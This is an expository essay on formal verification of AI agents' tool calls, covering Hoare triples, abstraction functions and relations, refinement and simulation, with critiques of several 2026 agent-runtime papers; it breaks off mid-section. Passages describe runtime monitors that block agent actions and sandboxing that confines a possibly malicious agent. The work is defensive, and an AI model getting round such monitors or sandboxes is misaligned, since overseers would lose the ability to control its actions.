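# Abstraction Functions: How Tool Contracts for AI Agents Correspond to Real System State

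## Tool contracts and the state they describe

A tool contract pairs an operation that an AI agent can perform, such as deleting a file or sending an email, with a condition that must hold before the operation and another that holds after it. Both conditions refer to a simplified model of the system, in which a disk may be just a set of file names. An abstraction function maps each valid state of the real system to the model state that represents it. Without some such link, a proof about the model proves nothing about the real disk. Program verification has used such conditions since the late 1960s. Their use for agents built on language models is new, and nearly all of the agent research in this section appeared in 2026.

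### Tool calls and Hoare triples

A language model only produces text, so a developer who wants it to act on something has to supply tools. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes the steps of a tool call. The model emits a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, the developer's application runs the operation (Anthropic's servers do this for some tools, such as web search), and the result goes back into the conversation. An agent is a model working through many tool calls, and its runtime is the surrounding program that carries out the requests and may check them first. The model never receives the code behind a developer's tool, so it has to work out what happened on disk from the tool's description and the result of the call.

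Tool definitions usually contain little about what a call does to the system. *Tools* (2026) is part of the specification for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to models. It gives each tool definition a name, a human-readable description, a schema for the arguments, an optional schema for the output and optional annotations about behaviour, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server. There is no field for preconditions or postconditions, so these go in the description, where the model can read them. For example, the description is the place to mention that a server's shopping baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity. Results carry a flag, `isError`, for failures such as an invalid date, but the absence of an error does not establish anything about the state of the system.

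Contracts fill this gap with a notation from program verification. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote P {Q} R for the statement that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. Most later authors move the braces and write {P} C {Q}, where C is the program, P the precondition and Q the postcondition. This is a Hoare triple. For a tool call it might look like this:

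```
{ report.txt ∈ files }  delete_file("report.txt")  { report.txt ∉ files }
```

The triple means that if report.txt is among the files before the call, and the call finishes, then report.txt is not among the files afterwards. The condition that the call finishes comes from Hoare, whose rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates. The triple therefore implies nothing about a call that hangs.

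Two tools serve as running examples. Their model of the world consists of `files`, a set of paths, and `sent`, a list of messages. A prime marks the value after the call.

```
delete_file(path)
  precondition    path ∈ files
  postcondition   files′ = files without path,   sent′ = sent

send_email(to, body)
  precondition    to is a well-formed address
  postcondition   sent′ = sent followed by (to, body),   files′ = files
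```

Proofs about several calls in a row need the clauses about what stays the same. Hoare's rule of composition lets one infer P {Q1; Q2} R from P {Q1} R1 and R1 {Q2} R. Suppose an agent has to delete report.txt and then email Ana that it is gone. The result of the deletion, report.txt ∉ files, must still hold after the agent sends the email, and the clause files′ = files in the email contract guarantees this. One can then prove from the two contracts that at the end the file is absent and the message is in the list.

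A proof like this depends on the implementation conforming to the axioms, a condition Hoare made explicit. His example is integer overflow. On one machine the largest integer plus one is zero, on another it is still the largest integer, and a proof that uses one of these axioms need not hold on hardware that follows the other. Hoare could at least hope to prove conformity from the logic of the circuits. Someone who writes a contract for a commercial mail service usually has nothing to prove it from, so the contract itself serves as the axiom, and whether the service conforms to it is an open question each time.

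### System state, abstract state and recorded state

The conditions in a contract refer to "the state", which in work on agents can mean three different things. The *system state* is what is actually there, such as directory entries, data blocks, permissions, and a mail server's queue. The *abstract state* is the true description of the system state in the contract's vocabulary, here the actual current values of `files` and `sent`. It changes whenever the system changes in a way the vocabulary can express, even if nothing records the change. The *recorded state* is a copy of the abstract state that the agent's runtime stores and updates after each call, so it can be out of date.

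Take a directory with two files, to which a sync program and a colleague have access as well as the agent:

| Event | On the disk | Abstract state: `files` | Recorded state: `files` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | report.txt, notes.txt | {report.txt, notes.txt} | {report.txt, notes.txt} |
| The agent calls `delete_file("report.txt")` | notes.txt | {notes.txt} | {notes.txt} |
| The sync program restores report.txt | report.txt, notes.txt | {report.txt, notes.txt} | {notes.txt} |
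| The colleague deletes notes.txt | report.txt | {report.txt} | {notes.txt} |

By the last row, the record is wrong about both files. A runtime that checks preconditions against the record will allow `delete_file("notes.txt")`, although that file no longer exists, and block `delete_file("report.txt")`, which would have worked. A tool call can also cause a mismatch without any outside change, if the tool looks up a relative path in the wrong directory or returns success without deleting anything.

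A runtime can avoid some of this by checking the system instead of a record. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent, with 120,801 tool calls, and confirmed 9,595 calls that relied on something false about the environment. Files and paths accounted for 43% of these. The false assumptions were the language model's own, not entries in a stored table. Their detector parses each proposed action, extracts what it presupposes, such as that a path exists or that a module exports a certain name, and tests this with read-only probes of the live workspace. On 2,508 labelled actions, 94% of its warnings were correct. The detector allows a call when a probe cannot settle the matter, and it checks only preconditions, not what holds after the call.

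### ToolGate: a runtime with a recorded state

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds a runtime around a record, the state S, which is a set of entries that each have a key, a value and a type. For a question about today's weather in New York, the run starts with three entries: the query itself, a location ("New York") and a date ("today"). Each tool t has a contract {P_t} t {Q_t}. The precondition P_t is a test on S, and the postcondition Q_t is a test on S together with r, the result that the tool returned. Q_t is about the tool's reply, unlike Hoare's postcondition, which is about the state the program leaves behind.

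When the model asks for a tool, the runtime retrieves ten candidates by similarity of meaning, ranks them, and drops those whose precondition is false in the current record S_k. It runs one of the remaining tools and then applies this rule:

```
accept r   if  Q_t(S_k, r) holds and r is well-formed

S_k+1  =  Update_t(S_k, r)   if the runtime accepts r
S_k+1  =  S_k                otherwise
```

In the worked weather example, the first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny. Its postcondition requires a humidity field, which the reply lacks, so the runtime discards the reply and calls the second tool. That tool returns the same temperature and sky plus a humidity of 65, and the runtime records these values. Both checks test only the form of the reply, not whether it matches the actual weather in New York.

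Discarding a bad reply is harmless for a lookup but not for a tool that changes something, because the tool has already run by the time the runtime inspects r. If `delete_file` removes the file and then returns a malformed reply, the rule leaves the file in S. If `send_email` sends the message but returns a malformed reply, and the runtime moves on to another mail tool, Ana may well get the message twice.

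A smaller puzzle is how the precondition P_t can check a call's arguments, since it takes only the record as input and the pseudocode tests it before the model has generated any arguments. A condition such as path ∈ files needs the path, so the record would already have to contain the path under its own key. Liu and colleagues credit preconditions with catching invented arguments, so presumably their implementation also checks arguments somewhere.

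Liu and colleagues report that the runtime rejected 29.4% of all tool invocations on MCP-Universe, a benchmark that connects agents to running tool servers. Preconditions stopped 17.6% of invocations: 8.4% for invented values or entities, 5.1% for schema or format violations, and 4.1% for a missing earlier step. Postconditions stopped another 11.8%. These included what they call silent failures (6.3% of all invocations), in which an API returns a success code such as HTTP 200 but an empty list of results. Without the check, an agent may carry on as if it had made progress.

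The category is useful, but it also shows the limit of inspecting replies, because an empty list is sometimes the correct answer. After an agent deletes the last file in a directory, for example, a correct listing is empty, and a rule that requires non-empty results would reject it. The figures count rejections, and Liu and colleagues do not separate wrong replies from correct ones that looked odd. Still, the checks help on balance. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate over three groups of MCP-Universe tasks was 57.0% for the full system, 52.5% without the precondition check and 46.2% without the postcondition check.

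### What ToolGate's theorem covers

ToolGate's appendix also contains a soundness theorem, with a proof sketch by induction over the steps of a run. It starts from a definition. A contract is sound if, for every record S and result r,

```
P_t(S)  and  r = Exec(t, S)  and  Q_t(S, r)   imply   GoodState(Update_t(S, r))
```

where GoodState means that the new record is well-typed and consistent; for example, no key has two values. The theorem is that if every contract is sound and the initial record satisfies an invariant, then every later record satisfies it too and every step of the run is safe. A step is safe if, whenever the runtime accepts a result, the postcondition holds of that result and the runtime has applied the corresponding update.

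The part about safe steps is close to true by definition, since accepting a result already involves checking Q_t and the rest follows from the update rule. The part about the invariant has some content. It also requires the update to preserve the chosen invariant, a premise the appendix includes in its rule for single steps, because soundness as defined guarantees only GoodState. Bookkeeping errors matter, and the appendix contains one. Its example tool ListFiles stores each listing by adding an entry under the key `last_ls`. If this is read literally, a second listing from another directory would leave two values under that key.

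But Exec(t, S) is the result that tool t returns "under state S", where S is the record, and the disk appears nowhere in the formulas. If the result depended only on the record, listing a directory twice with the same record would have to return the same files, whatever a sync program had done in between. Liu and colleagues call the executor ideal, which is fair enough for a proof sketch, but this idealisation leaves out the disk, which a reader might take the theorem to be about.

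A fake `delete_file` tool that always returns "deleted" and does nothing else can have a contract that is sound by the definition above. The precondition is that the path is in the recorded `files`, the postcondition is that the reply is "deleted", and the update removes the path from the record. The record stays well-typed, every step is safe, and the theorem applies in full, even though every file is still on the disk. The paper describes the record as "trusted" information about the world, but that trust needs a basis other than the theorem.

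ListFiles, as specified in the appendix, has the opposite problem. The record holds a symbolic copy of the file system under the key `fs`, and the postcondition requires the returned listing to equal the one in that copy. In the table above, after the sync program has restored report.txt, an accurate listing contains report.txt but the copy does not, so the check fails. The runtime then discards the listing, which was the only evidence that could have corrected the stale copy, and keeps the copy. A runtime could instead respond to the mismatch by checking the disk again, but the update rule does not provide for that.

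### Labels, traces and plans

*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) describes state in much less detail than ToolGate, where a key can hold a file listing. Its state is a set of labels from a fixed vocabulary, such as a label for the availability of an event identifier. A contract lists the labels that a tool requires and produces, along with a risk level and an optional cost. It can't list labels that a call makes false, so a deletion could add "file deleted" without removing "file exists". The labels are used to decide which tool to show the model next, and they work well for that purpose. In 102 simulated tasks with mocked tools, the success rate was 98% with contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation and execution traces, compared with 99% with the benchmark's reference contracts.

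Several models inferred from the documentation that a calendar search produces a list of events, whereas in the reference contract it produces a specific event identifier. The filter offered the right next tool in 84.1% of steps when contracts were inferred from documentation alone, and in every step when they were inferred with traces. Neither description of the search is false. Babu and Iyer write that their reference contracts are operational labels for one benchmark "rather than universal semantic truths". Such a label is useful if the next call works, which is a separate question from whether it describes a calendar accurately.

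Contracts can also govern the calls themselves. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write rules over the trace, the ordered record of an agent's tool calls, in a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In their example, a refund needs prior approval and may not exceed $42, so the monitor stops a $50 refund before it runs. This avoids most of the correspondence problem, because the runtime directly records that the agent called `delete_file("report.txt")` and received "ok". However, the rule covers only the call, not what happened to the file. For a customer-service benchmark, Xiao and colleagues encoded 37 policy rules that depend on tool names, arguments and the order of calls, but left out rules that need facts from the database. They also state that withholding a result from the agent does not undo what the tool did,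 a problem that also applies to ToolGate's rejected calls.

In the sections that follow, "refinement" means a relation between a system and a model in which the model allows every observable behaviour of the system. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) uses the word for turning a user's instruction into a plan. For example, an instruction to transfer $500 to Alice if the balance exceeds $1000 becomes a balance check and then a transfer, with the precondition that the balance is known. Whether a plan captures an instruction matters (here the transfer's precondition omits the $1000 threshold), but that question concerns people's intentions and is not the subject here. Only RefineAct's handling of state is relevant. After each approved action, the verifier records that step's postcondition as an established fact, without a full model of the environment, so its record reflects the plan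 and may not match what is on disk.

To rule out the fake `delete_file`, a definition of soundness has to mention the disk. Let c be the system state before the call and c′ the state after it. Whenever the record S is a true description of c, the updated record Update_t(S, r) must be a true description of c′. The fake tool fails this test because c′ still contains the file. But the test depends on the meaning of "true description", which is not yet defined. For example, it is unclear whether `files` = {notes.txt} describes a disk on which report.txt sits in a trash folder, or one on which another program still holds report.txt open. The definition must therefore also specify how the contract's terms relate to the system.

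## Abstraction functions, abstraction relations and representation invariants

Hoare (1972), in *Proof of correctness of data representations*, gave the definition that ToolGate's theorem lacks. He considered programs written in terms of an abstract object, such as a set, that is stored in a more concrete form, such as an array and a counter. His method lets a programmer prove things about the set, and prove separately that the array and counter behave like the set. Tool contracts have the same structure, with a disk or a mail server in place of the array.

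Hoare had variables inside one program in mind, but his method is not limited to them. Shaw (2025) argues in *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems* that anyone who adds a layer of abstraction to a system takes on the same obligations. They must provide a well-defined mapping between the abstraction and the implementation, ensure that the effect of each abstract operation matches what the implementation does, and ensure that the implementation handles everything the abstraction can describe.

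### Hoare's method

Write c for a system state. The *representation invariant* I(c) is a condition that marks the well-formed system states. The *abstraction function* α takes each well-formed c to the abstract state α(c) that it represents. For each tool, let `real` be what the tool does to the system and `model` what the contract prescribes for the abstract state. The obligation is then:

```
whenever I(c) holds and the precondition holds of α(c):

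    I(real(c))     and     α(real(c)) = model(α(c))
```

Lecture notes from the University of Washington give the equation in this form, together with a check that every initial system state represents a legal abstract state. Gannon, Hamlet and Mills (1984), in *Functional Semantics of Modules*, draw it as a square:

```
   α(c)  ----- model ----->  abstract state after the call
    ^                              ^
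    | α                            | α
    |                              |
    c    ----- real ------>  system state after the call
```

Two routes lead from the bottom left corner to the top right. On one, we run the real operation and then abstract from the result. On the other, we abstract first and then apply the contract's operation. The square *commutes* if both routes always end at the same abstract state. Gannon and colleagues prove that if every operation's square commutes under the same abstraction function, the square for any sequence of calls also commutes.

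The equation presupposes that the contract fixes a single outcome, which many contracts don't. Wulf, London and Shaw (1976), in *Abstraction and Verification in Alphard*, a report on an experimental programming language, give the example of an operation that selects an arbitrary element of a set. Two arrays can hold the same elements in different orders. An implementation that takes the first element will then return different answers for the same set, and both answers are correct. Hoare's rule, in their restatement, copes with this because it uses conditions and not equations:

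```
{ I(c) and P(α(c)) }   operation   { I(c) and Q(α(c)) }
```

P and Q are the contract's precondition and postcondition, and c after the operation means the new system state. Wulf and colleagues split the proof of this triple into smaller steps. One step, which is easy to forget with tools, is to show that the implementation's own input condition holds whenever the contract's precondition does. Suppose a mail server refuses to delete messages under a legal hold, but the contract's precondition is only that the message exists. The contract then permits calls that the server will reject, and a more careful postcondition can't fix this.

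The invariant appears on both sides of the triple, so every operation may assume it at the start and must ensure it at the end, but it can be false in between. *Class invariants* (Meyer, 2016) uses the example of a bank account that stores a list of deposits, a list of withdrawals and a balance, where the balance must equal total deposits minus total withdrawals. A withdrawal has to change the balance and add to a list, so the invariant is false between the two writes. This is harmless as long as nothing reads the account between them, but concurrent database transactions need specific measures to prevent such reads.

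### Direction, merging and gaps

The map runs from the system to the model because the reverse is usually not a function. In the lecture slides *Abstraction Functions*, Perkins (2023) points out that the lists [a, b] and [b, a] might each represent the set {a, b}, so the set does not determine the list. This direction also suits the purpose, which is to learn what a given table or disk represents in the contract's terms.

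The history of the terminology is slightly confusing. Meyer writes that Hoare's paper has a "representation function" from abstract to concrete objects, and calls this a slip. But Wulf and colleagues, who took the method from Hoare's paper four years after it appeared, use the same name for a map from concrete to abstract, so the confusion may come more from the name than from the mathematics. The University of Washington lecture slide *Correctness of ADTs* credits the many-to-one version of the function to the computer scientists Barbara Liskov and John Guttag. MIT, where Liskov worked, teaches the idea under the names "abstraction function" and "rep invariant". In MIT's *Abstraction Functions & Rep Invariants* (2022), the function is often many-to-one and often partial, and the invariant is true of exactly those states on which the function is defined.

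Many-to-one functions are what make contracts short. Leino and Nelson discuss the C procedure `putchar`, which writes one character to the output, in *Data abstraction and information hiding* (2001). A full list of what a call may change includes buffers, the internal state of device drivers, device registers, the disk and the network. In abstract terms, the call changes a sequence of bytes. Likewise, the clause files′ = files in the `send_email` contract does not require the disk to stay the same bit for bit. Free space and access times may change, provided that α gives the same set of paths before and after. (If the mail program leaves a queue file on the same disk, the clause is false, unless α ignores the directory where such files go.)

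Some operations change only what α leaves out. Perkins describes a lookup that moves the item it finds to the front of the list, so that finding it again is faster. The stored list changes but still represents the same set, so a caller who knows only the set can't detect the change.

The abstraction function is undefined for system states that do not represent anything. Gannon and colleagues store a rational number as a numerator and a denominator, so the pair (3, 0) represents no number. MIT also expects every abstract value to have at least one representation. Tools often fail to meet this requirement in small ways. For example, an abstract model may allow any string as a file name, while the disk limits its length. This mismatch is harmful only if the contract for `create_file` omits the limit from its precondition, because the postcondition then describes a state that the disk can't reach.

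### Deleting a row in a messages table

Many applications do not remove a database row when a user deletes something. They write the time of deletion into a column, often called `deleted_at`, and treat rows with a time in that column as deleted. Programmers call this a soft delete. Suppose an agent has a tool for a table `messages` with columns `id`, `folder` and `deleted_at`:

```
delete_message(id)
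  precondition    id ∈ live
  postcondition   live′ = live without id

I(c):   no two rows have the same id
α(c):   live = the set of ids whose deleted_at is null
```

Here are four states of the table. The first is the starting point, and the others come up below.

| State | Rows (id, folder, deleted_at) | α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the call | (1, inbox, null), (2, inbox, null), (3, inbox, 3 Nov) | {1, 2} |
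| After the call, with a timestamp | (1, inbox, null), (2, inbox, 1 Dec), (3, inbox, 3 Nov) | {1} |
| After the call, with a change of folder | (1, inbox, null), (2, trash, null), (3, inbox, 3 Nov) | {1, 2} |
| After a faulty import | (1, inbox, null), (2, inbox, 1 Dec), (2, inbox, null), (3, inbox, 3 Nov) | undefined |

The agent calls `delete_message(2)`. The contract takes {1, 2} to {1}, so any correct implementation has to leave the table in a state that α maps to {1}. This one does:

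```
UPDATE messages SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 2
```

Row 2 now has a time in `deleted_at`, the other rows are unchanged, and α maps the table to {1}. The ids are still unique, so the invariant holds. To prove the tool correct, one would make the same argument for an arbitrary valid table and an arbitrary live id.

Now suppose that another developer writes the tool like this:

```
UPDATE messages SET folder = 'trash' WHERE id = 2
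```

The route through the model still ends at {1}, but the route through the table ends at {1, 2} because `deleted_at` is still null in row 2, so the square does not commute. This bug is less obvious than the one in the fake `delete_file` tool, which did nothing. Here the row changed, the database reports one updated row, and a mail client that hides the trash folder will no longer show the message. But a tool that lists live messages by checking `deleted_at` will still return it.

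The last state in the table violates the invariant. After the correct deletion, an administrator merges in an old backup. Because the database table has no uniqueness constraint, message 2 now has two rows, one with a deletion time and one without. The formula for α still gives {1, 2}, but the rows conflict about whether message 2 is deleted. The invariant excludes such database tables so that α doesn't have to be defined for them.

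Code can also depend on the invariant. The `UPDATE` statement with the timestamp would happen to fix this table, since it writes to every row with id 2. An implementation that fetches the first row with the right id and sets the time only in that row is correct on every valid table. On this table, it would overwrite the time in the row that already has one and leave the other row live.

The fault here could lie in the deletion code or in the import. Slides from the University of Washington show the same problem in a class that stores a set of characters as a list. A client inserts "a" twice and deletes it once, and the set still contains "a". Either `delete` should remove every occurrence or `insert` should refuse duplicates, and we need to know the invariant to decide which. Likewise, if the invariant requires unique ids, the import is at fault. If it allows duplicates, every deletion has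 to handle all of them.

### Same code, different function

The contract for `delete_message` never mentions `deleted_at`. Its postcondition can stay exactly as it is while α changes, and then different implementations satisfy it. Consider three candidates for the set that `live` refers to:

- *visible*: ids whose `deleted_at` is null and whose folder is not the trash
- *undeleted*: ids whose `deleted_at` is null, as above
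- *stored*: ids of all rows in the table

There is also a third way to write the tool, `DELETE FROM messages WHERE id = 2`, which removes the row. Starting from the same three rows, the implementations compare as follows:

| Implementation | *visible* (should be {1}) | *undeleted* (should be {1}) | *stored* (should be {1, 3}) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move to trash | {1}, right | {1, 2}, wrong | {1, 2, 3}, wrong |
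| Write a timestamp | {1}, right | {1}, right | {1, 2, 3}, wrong |
| Remove the row | {1}, right | {1}, right | {1, 3}, right |

Moving the message to the trash was a bug under the earlier abstraction function but is correct under *visible*, while the timestamp was correct but is wrong under *stored*. Someone who asks an agent to delete a message because it contains a password presumably means *stored*, or something stronger, while someone tidying an inbox probably means *visible*. The abstraction function is therefore part of the contract's claim, and a contract that gives only the postcondition isn't yet true or false of any implementation.

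Removing the row is right in all three columns, which might suggest that it is the safe choice. It stops being right once the agent also has a tool for undoing deletions:

```
restore_message(id)
  precondition    id ∉ live
  postcondition   live′ = live with id
```

Under *undeleted*, writing a timestamp and removing the row both produce tables that map to the abstract state {1}. `restore_message(2)` can reach {1, 2} by clearing the timestamp, but it can't recover the message if the row was removed. The contract allows only one of these results from {1}, so no implementation of `restore_message` can be correct on both tables. An abstraction function may map several system states to one abstract state only if the contracts hold from each of them.

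The usual repair is to make the abstract state a pair, `live` and `trash`, where `trash` is the set of ids that have a deletion time. The precondition for restoring becomes id ∈ trash, and the contract for deletion gains the clause trash′ = trash ∪ {id}. Under this abstraction function, removing the row is no longer a correct deletion.

Changing α to suit one faulty operation rarely works, because the other operations have to satisfy their contracts under the same function. In Perkins's example, a class for sets of characters has an `insert` that encrypts each character before storing it and a `member` that searches for the unencrypted character. If α gives the characters as stored, `insert` is wrong. With an α that gives the decrypted characters, `insert` is correct but `member` is wrong, because it looks for the plain "a" among encrypted characters. *Abstract interpretation as anti-refinement*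 (2013) makes the general point that any correspondence can be chosen as long as all operations use the same one.

This is easy to get wrong when different teams write the tools. A deletion tool correct under *visible* and a listing tool correct under *undeleted* may each pass their own tests, but an agent that uses both will delete a message and then still find it in the list.

Grossman (2014), in *Abstraction Functions*, an earlier version of the slides that Perkins uses, remarks that programmers document invariants more often and more carefully than abstraction functions. If anything, this imbalance is greater in databases. A programmer can state in the schema that ids are unique, and the database will enforce it, but there is no standard place to state that a null in `deleted_at` means that a message exists. That knowledge tends to be found only in the queries of the applications that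 read the table.

### Several valid descriptions of one state

An abstraction function gives each well-formed system state exactly one abstract state, which is too strict for some contracts. For example, an agent might have a budget of €1,000 and a runtime that adds the maximum possible cost of each payment to a recorded total. The agent might have spent €430 when the recorded total, which is an upper bound on its spending, is €500.

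The bound of €500 describes any actual amount from zero to €500. A function can handle that, since it may map many system states to one abstract state. But the actual €430 also has many correct bounds, such as €500, €600 or €1,000. A function would have to pick one, and the amount spent doesn't determine which, since the bound depends on how cautious the earlier estimates were.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, therefore use an *abstraction relation*. Their system requires an agent to supply a machine-checkable proof, before each tool call, that the call respects an agreed contract. They need to connect the contract's state to the world, and a recorded bound on spending is their example of a description that a relation can handle. An abstraction relation R(c, a) holds when a is a valid description of c. For the budget, and for the special case of a function,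 it looks like this:

```
budget:      R(c, b)   if and only if   spent(c) ≤ b
function:    R(c, a)   if and only if   I(c) and a = α(c)
```

With an abstraction relation R, the commuting square becomes a slightly weaker condition. If R(c, a) holds, a satisfies the precondition, and the tool can take the system from c to c′, then the contract must allow some abstract state a′ after a such that R(c′, a′) holds. For example, suppose the agent makes a payment that can cost at most €100 but actually costs €87. The upper bound on spending rises from €500 to €600 and the actual total rises from €430 to €517, so the new bound is still valid. If we instead used a function that returns the exact amount spent, the contract would give a total of €530 when the actual total is €517, and the square would fail to commute even though nothing has gone wrong.

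A looser correspondence supports fewer conclusions. From an upper bound of €600 on an agent's spending, one can conclude that it has stayed within €1,000, but not that it has spent at least €500 and so qualifies for a discount. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a trading agent's record of a price describes the world if the market-data service reported that price at the recorded time. Later price movements can't make such a record false, but it also gives no assurance about what a trade would cost now.

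At the extreme, a relation that holds between every system state and every abstract state satisfies the condition trivially and supports no conclusions about the system. A proof checker can't judge whether the relation means what people need it to mean, so somebody has to read it and decide.

With R in place of "true description", the soundness test for a recorded state S and a tool's reply r becomes:

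```
whenever R(c, S) holds, the precondition holds of S,
the call takes the system from c to c′, and the runtime accepts r:

    R(c′, Update(S, r))
```

Let R(c, S) hold when the recorded `files` is exactly the set of paths on the disk. The fake `delete_file` tool then fails the test, but it would pass if R held for every c and S.

### Representation exposure

Hoare's method checks a list of operations one by one, which is enough only if nothing else changes the state. Wulf and colleagues make this condition explicit by stating that only the associated operations may manipulate the representation directly. They also observe that the invariant needs to cover only the states that a finite sequence of these operations can reach. Both points depend on the list being complete.

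*Representation exposure* occurs when code outside a class can change the representation of its objects. MIT's example is a class for tweets that are meant to be immutable. One method returns the tweet's timestamp. A client that wants to post a retweet an hour later fetches the timestamp and adds an hour to it. But the method returned the same object that the original tweet uses, so the original tweet's time also moves by an hour. In a similar example from Meyer, another part of the program holds a reference to the bank account's list of deposits and adds a deposit of 80. The balance stays the same, so the account's invariant is now false, even though every routine involved preserves the invariant of its own class.

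Programming languages offer some protection against this. A class can make its fields private and return copies of its data, which is how MIT repairs the tweet class. Leino and Nelson describe Hoare's approach as also requiring all the concrete variables behind an abstraction to be in one module, a requirement they found too restrictive even for a programming language's standard libraries.

In most of the systems that agents work on, a tool's own code cannot guarantee that a representation invariant holds. A support engineer, a migration script, or a second application that uses the trash folder differently can run any `UPDATE` on `messages` if they have write access to the database. If "deleted" also means that a message no longer appears in searches, then part of the representation is in a search index, which other programs also write to.

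Some outside changes break the invariant, as the backup import did. After that, α is undefined and none of the contracts applies until someone repairs the table. Other outside changes leave a valid table and are harder to notice. Suppose the agent deletes message 2 and a colleague restores it in the mail client a minute later. The abstract state goes from {1} back to {1, 2}. Every tool's square still commutes, and every contract is still true of every call. But the agent can no longer assume that 2 ∉ live still holds when its next call starts, because neither call's contract covers the minute in between.

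One response is to model the other parties by listing what they might do and keeping only the conclusions that hold in every case. If the colleague can restore any message at any time, we can still conclude that message 2 was not live when the call finished. Ciliberto and colleagues show that if the possible outside changes during every call include one that violates the contract, no proof can succeed and the runtime rejects every call, which may keep the system safe but also makes it useless. An outside change that affects the world but not the record is a separate problem. It can make the record false, and listing more possible changes to the record does not fix that.

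They prefer to respond by restricting access. The agent runs in a sandbox, the runtime keeps the credentials, and the checked tool calls are the agent's only way to act on the system. The list of operations therefore covers everything the agent can do to the system, even if the agent is malicious. Other people and programs can still change the system, so a proof needs assumptions about what they do.

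## Simulation: keeping the correspondence over a sequence of calls

The conditions so far apply to one tool call at a time. A task may take an agent dozens of calls, and the system also changes between them, as a mail server works through its queue, a nightly job deletes old rows, or a colleague restores a message. To draw conclusions about the whole task, we need the correspondence to hold through all of these changes. The usual way to prove this is to treat every change as a step, check that each step preserves the correspondence, and then apply induction.

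### Transition systems, traces and refinement

*Forward and Backward Simulations* (Lynch and Vaandrager, 1995) puts the main proof methods of this kind into a single framework. Its basic object is a *transition system*, which the paper calls an automaton. A transition system has a set of states, one or more start states, a set of actions, and a set of steps. Each step consists of a state, an action and a next state. One special action stands for everything internal, and all other actions are visible. A run begins in a start state and follows steps. Its *trace* is the sequence of its visible actions, and the observable behaviour of a system is the set of traces of its runs. A system *refines* a model if every trace of the system is also a trace of the model.

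A set of tool contracts gives a transition system whose states are the abstract states. For example, the contract for `delete_message` supplies a step from {1, 2} to {1} with the visible action `delete_message(2)`. Where a precondition is false, the model has no step for the call. The comparison therefore covers only runs in which every call meets its precondition. (Alternatively, one can let the model go to any state whatsoever after a bad call.)

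Refinement is useful only if we choose the right actions to be visible. If only the calls to `delete_file` and its replies are visible, the fake tool has exactly the same traces as a correct one, so it refines the contract. If the replies of a listing tool are also visible, the fake tool has a trace in which it reports deleting report.txt but the file still appears in a later listing. The model has no such trace, so refinement fails. For email, the visible actions should include the message's arrival in Ana's inbox, even though the agent doesn't see it.

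### Forward simulation

Comparing whole sets of traces directly is hard, since there are usually infinitely many of them. A *forward simulation* reduces the problem to single steps. It is a relation R between system states c and abstract states a that meets two conditions:

```
start:  for every start state c there is a start state a with R(c, a)

step:   whenever R(c, a) holds and the system has a step from c to c′,
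        the model can get from a to some a′ with R(c′, a′),
        showing the same visible action (or none, if the step is internal)
```

The step condition is the weakened commuting square for abstraction relations, with visible actions added. It now applies to every change to the system, including those no tool makes. For example, if a colleague can restore messages, the model must include a step for restoring them, or the simulation fails even if every tool is correct.

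If a forward simulation R exists, the system refines the model. To prove this, take any run of the system through states c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. The start condition gives an abstract start state a₀ with R(c₀, a₀). Now suppose we have built an abstract run that ends in aₙ, has the same trace as the system's run up to cₙ, and satisfies R(cₙ, aₙ). When the system steps to cₙ₊₁, the model can get from aₙ to some aₙ₊₁ with the same visible action and with R(cₙ₊₁, aₙ₊₁), by the step condition. We append these steps to the abstract run, and by induction the two traces agree for as long as the system runs. The construction never revises an earlier choice, so it also works for infinite runs.

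A forward simulation that gives each system state exactly one abstract state is called a *refinement mapping*, a term from *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1991). Lynch and Vaandrager call the function a "refinement", which is easy to confuse with refinement between systems. Refinement mappings extend Hoare's abstraction functions from single operations to whole systems, as *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) notes.

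The step condition has to hold only for states that a run can reach. Lamport and Merz give an example of a system that reads integers and outputs their average. One can't prove its step condition for a state in which the stored sequence contains the word "ready" in place of a number, even though the condition looks obviously true. No run reaches such a state, but the step condition doesn't include that fact, so one has to prove separately, as an invariant, that the sequence contains only integers. The representation invariant of the messages table serves the same purpose.

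### Stuttering

Many steps change the system without changing its abstract state. Suppose that the timestamp version of `delete_message` writes and replies in a single step, and that `live` is the set of ids whose `deleted_at` is null:

| Step of the system | Visible action | `live` before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool writes a deletion time into row 2 and replies | `delete_message(2)` | {1, 2} → {1} |
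| A nightly job removes row 3, which a user deleted weeks ago | none | {1} → {1} |
| The database moves row 1 to another disk page | none | {1} → {1} |

The last two are *stuttering steps*. The model matches them by staying in the same state, which the step condition permits because "getting from a to a′" may take no steps. In Lamport and Merz's example, a clock that shows hours and minutes also satisfies the specification of an hour clock, but only if that specification allows the 59 steps in which the minute changes and the hour stays the same.

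Whether a step stutters depends on the abstraction. If the abstract state also includes `trash`, the set of messages that can still be restored, then the nightly job changes the abstract state. A model in which only `delete_message` and `restore_message` affect `trash` has no step that matches the job, so the proof fails there. The failure points to a real error in the contracts, because an agent could conclude from them that it can restore message 3 next month.

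The model can also take several steps where the system takes one. The definition above allows this, but Abadi and Lamport's refinement mappings require each system step to match one model step or none. In their example, a clock advances ten seconds per step, while its specification advances one. Only the hours and minutes are visible, so both clocks show the same thing, but no refinement mapping exists until someone adds extra stuttering steps to the ten-second clock.

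A simulation that allows stuttering rules out wrong visible actions but doesn't guarantee that any visible action happens. A service that accepts a call and then moves rows around forever still passes the test, because its visible trace stops after the call and the model has that trace too.

### The queued email

So far, a forward simulation could look like the only tool one needs. But a perfectly correct mail service may not have one. Suppose that the author of a contract thinks of sending as immediate and records an outcome with each message:

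```
send_email(to, body)
  postcondition   sent′ = sent followed by (to, body, outcome),
                  where outcome is "delivered" or "bounced"
```

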